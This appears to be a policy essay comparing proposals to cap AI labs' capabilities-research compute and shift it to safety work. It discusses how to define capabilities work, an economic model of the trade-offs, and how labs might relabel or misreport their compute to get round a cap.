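A cap needs a rule for which jobs count toward it. Larsen and Dean would count any compute that improves capabilities, even if the work also improves safety. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give, but think the exact wording matters little as long as labs can't use the exempt compute to make large capability gains.

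In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for a definition under which cutting the covered compute would slow progress substantially, even if companies rearranged or relabeled their work to avoid the cut. They also want reasonable experts to mostly agree on how to classify a given job. A definition that covered everything an AI company does would meet these criteria. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one because it leaves labs compute for safety work and for giving outsiders access to the models, which spreads both the models' benefits and knowledge of what they can do.

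Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than leave useful capabilities work uncounted. They think jobs that use very little compute hardly matter, however those jobs are classified. The main internal exemptions are for narrow kinds of safety work and product development, and Westover and Sheffield would drop either or both if auditors found them too hard to judge.

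Compute used for safety could be difficult to separate from compute used to advance capabilities. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is safety work if a lab does it separately, on a finished model. But labs can mix refusal tasks with programming tasks in the same reinforcement learning run, and that run makes the model more capable. Under Larsen and Dean's rule, the whole run would count toward the cap. A lab near its cap would then have a reason to separate the two kinds of training even if combining them produced a safer model.

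The compute used for a customer's conversation counts as ordinary inference until the lab trains on that conversation, and then it counts towards capabilities. The lab may decide to do so months after publishing its figures for the fortnight. As a precaution, auditors could count every conversation the lab has permission to train on, but the cap would then apply to much of the compute used to serve customers.

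Another awkward case is an engineer who uses a coding agent to make the lab's inference software faster. This looks like product development because customers get quicker answers. But the generating phase of reinforcement learning is also inference, so the same software could let researchers run more of it. The agent may use almost no compute but make possible experiments that use a great deal. Those experiments would still count toward the cap, but the lab could do more with each GPU-hour.

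An earlier AI Futures Project plan, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026), avoids part of this problem. It suggested that at least 70% of compute go to outside customers and at least 25% to "transparent" safety work. Auditors wouldn't have to decide whether that work was really about safety, because the lab would have to publish nearly all its code and results, so anything that improved its models would also help its competitors. Those minimums leave at most 5% for all other work, which is much stricter than a 15% cap on capabilities.

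### Whether customers or researchers should give up the chips

Larsen and Dean would move compute from capabilities research to safety. Gan (2026), an economist, asks in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* whether it would be cheaper to take that compute from customers. He models one lab during a period of very fast progress that starts when AI can automate coding and ends 18 months later, when AI outperforms the best human experts. The lab gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

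Research speed in the baseline depends on the square root of compute:

research speed ∝ model capability factor × (research share × total compute)^0.5

Halving the research share therefore cuts speed to 71% of what it was. It delays the end of the period by only 4.1 months, because the slower lab reaches the later stages when it has more chips. For a cut from 66% to 15%, the same equation gives a delay of about nine months, somewhat less than Larsen and Dean's estimate.

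If the extra compute for safety comes from serving customers, they lose some service now, but better models arrive on schedule. If it comes from capabilities research, the lab has more time to learn about safety before it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at each dangerous level. Customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that research will no longer need at the end of the period.

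Gan compares the two sources after customers have given up enough compute to raise safety's share to about 15%. Effects in the table are relative to the effect of taking one more unit of compute from customers, which equals 1.

| Source of the next unit of safety compute | Reduction in risk | Service customers lose | Risk reduction per unit of lost service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
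| Research, if customers can later use all the chips it frees | 1.25 | 1.68 | 0.74 |
| Research, if customers can use none of them | 1.25 | 0.94 | 1.33 |

Taking compute from research reduces risk by a quarter more than taking it from customers in either case, so the better source depends on how much customers lose from the delay. Taking it from research causes the smaller loss if customers would end up with less than 63.5% of the lab's compute after the period, and taking it from customers does if their share would be higher.

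The threshold depends on the assumptions. When research has a larger share, taking one percentage point from it causes less delay. Once research has more than about 64% of compute, it is better to take compute from research than from customers, even if customers can use every freed chip. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than paying customers, and concludes that Anthropic should take the compute from research. But some of that 73% may be free users, safety work or idle chips. If these came to 10 percentage points, research would have 63%, and it would again be better to take compute from customers.

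Taking compute from research rather than from customers also becomes more attractive as society asks for more safety, because each further chip taken from customers hurts them more than the last. But if labs learn less than about a sixth as much about safety from the extra time and compute as Gan assumes, slowing research reduces risk by less than taking the compute from customers does.

Wherever the compute for safety comes from, Gan finds that the lab should do more safety work early, relative to serving customers, because early knowledge reduces all the later risks. In his baseline, early safety work using compute taken from customers lowers the chance of losing control of AI from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The 75% is an AI Futures Project judgement that Gan puts into the model, so these figures illustrate how the trade-off works and are not forecasts. The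 model also has only one lab and represents competition only as a rule that no stage of progress may arrive more than 12 months late.

### What a cap would cost, and what could weaken it

That rule reflects the AI Futures Project's view that a rival would need about a year to catch up. A one-year delay would therefore erase the leading labs' advantage if their rivals kept their pace. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American labs would also slow Chinese labs, which would have weaker models to distil and worse methods to steal. MiniMax's use of Claude suggests that this effect is real. But MiniMax also had a large experiment budget of its own, which a cap on American labs wouldn't reduce, so the reply is strongest for companies that mostly copy.

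American labs have the same worry about each other. A lab that slows down alone can lose customers and staff to one that doesn't, and without audits it can't prove that it has slowed down. Larsen and Dean hope that verified figures would let labs trust one another enough to start voluntarily. Leicht is more confident that the government will step in. He expects politicians to want a slowdown soon, whatever China does, and to choose a blunt policy if nobody has prepared a better one.

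The cap would give customers more compute but older models. In the example charts, their compute rises 2.7-fold. Gan measures service as compute multiplied by model quality, so the extra compute makes up for models up to 2.7 times worse. In his scenario, quality rises tenfold in 18 months. At a steady rate, models would be 2.7 times worse when they were about eight months late. Customers would therefore gain from the cap at first but lose from it by the end of a one-year delay. They would gain for longer if progress were slower than in Gan's scenario.

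The lab could sell the extra capacity. Anthropic and Google both had more demand than they could serve in 2026, so the first chips moved to serving customers would probably earn a good return. Selling 2.7 times as much would be harder without cutting prices, especially if the models improved more slowly.

Labs may also refuse to reveal so much about their work, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment. The proposed reports would be much less detailed than that assessment, because they would give a single total for all capabilities work and describe only exempt projects. The log would also leave out the transcripts of customers whose contracts forbid the lab from keeping their data. Lifland considers publication desirable but less important than the audit, so a lab could show its figures to auditors alone. The auditors would still see a great deal, including the code and data behind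 each research job.

Even under a perfectly enforced cap, capabilities could still advance, because researchers with fewer chips would choose their experiments more carefully and look harder for methods that need less compute. How far that would offset the cap depends on how well labour can replace experiment compute, a question that is also unsettled in the dispute over Anthropic's acceleration. The cap would also weaken as the fleet grew, since the same share would amount to more compute. Lifland and colleagues therefore wanted the government to measure what models can do and adjust the required shares in response.

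Labs might also misreport their compute use. Leicht thinks limits of this kind are fairly easy to game. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic audit isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

Another way to slow research is to make labs use older models for it. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, prefers restricting the internal use of new models to moving compute. Two of the proposal's supporters, elifland and romeo (2026), rate a compute cap as about as good as such restrictions or slightly better in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a delay in using new models has more effect in the long term.

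Some people who want a slowdown doubt that labs will accept anything so strict. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that labs promise a quarter of their compute to safety by the time their models score 205 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, where GPT-6 Astra scores 169. ptd admits that this isn't enough, but thinks labs could agree to it and that it would set a precedent for stronger commitments. Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute in the week it measured in July. If R&D took two-thirds of all its compute, safety's share of the total was roughly 4%, and the promise would still require raising that share about sixfold.
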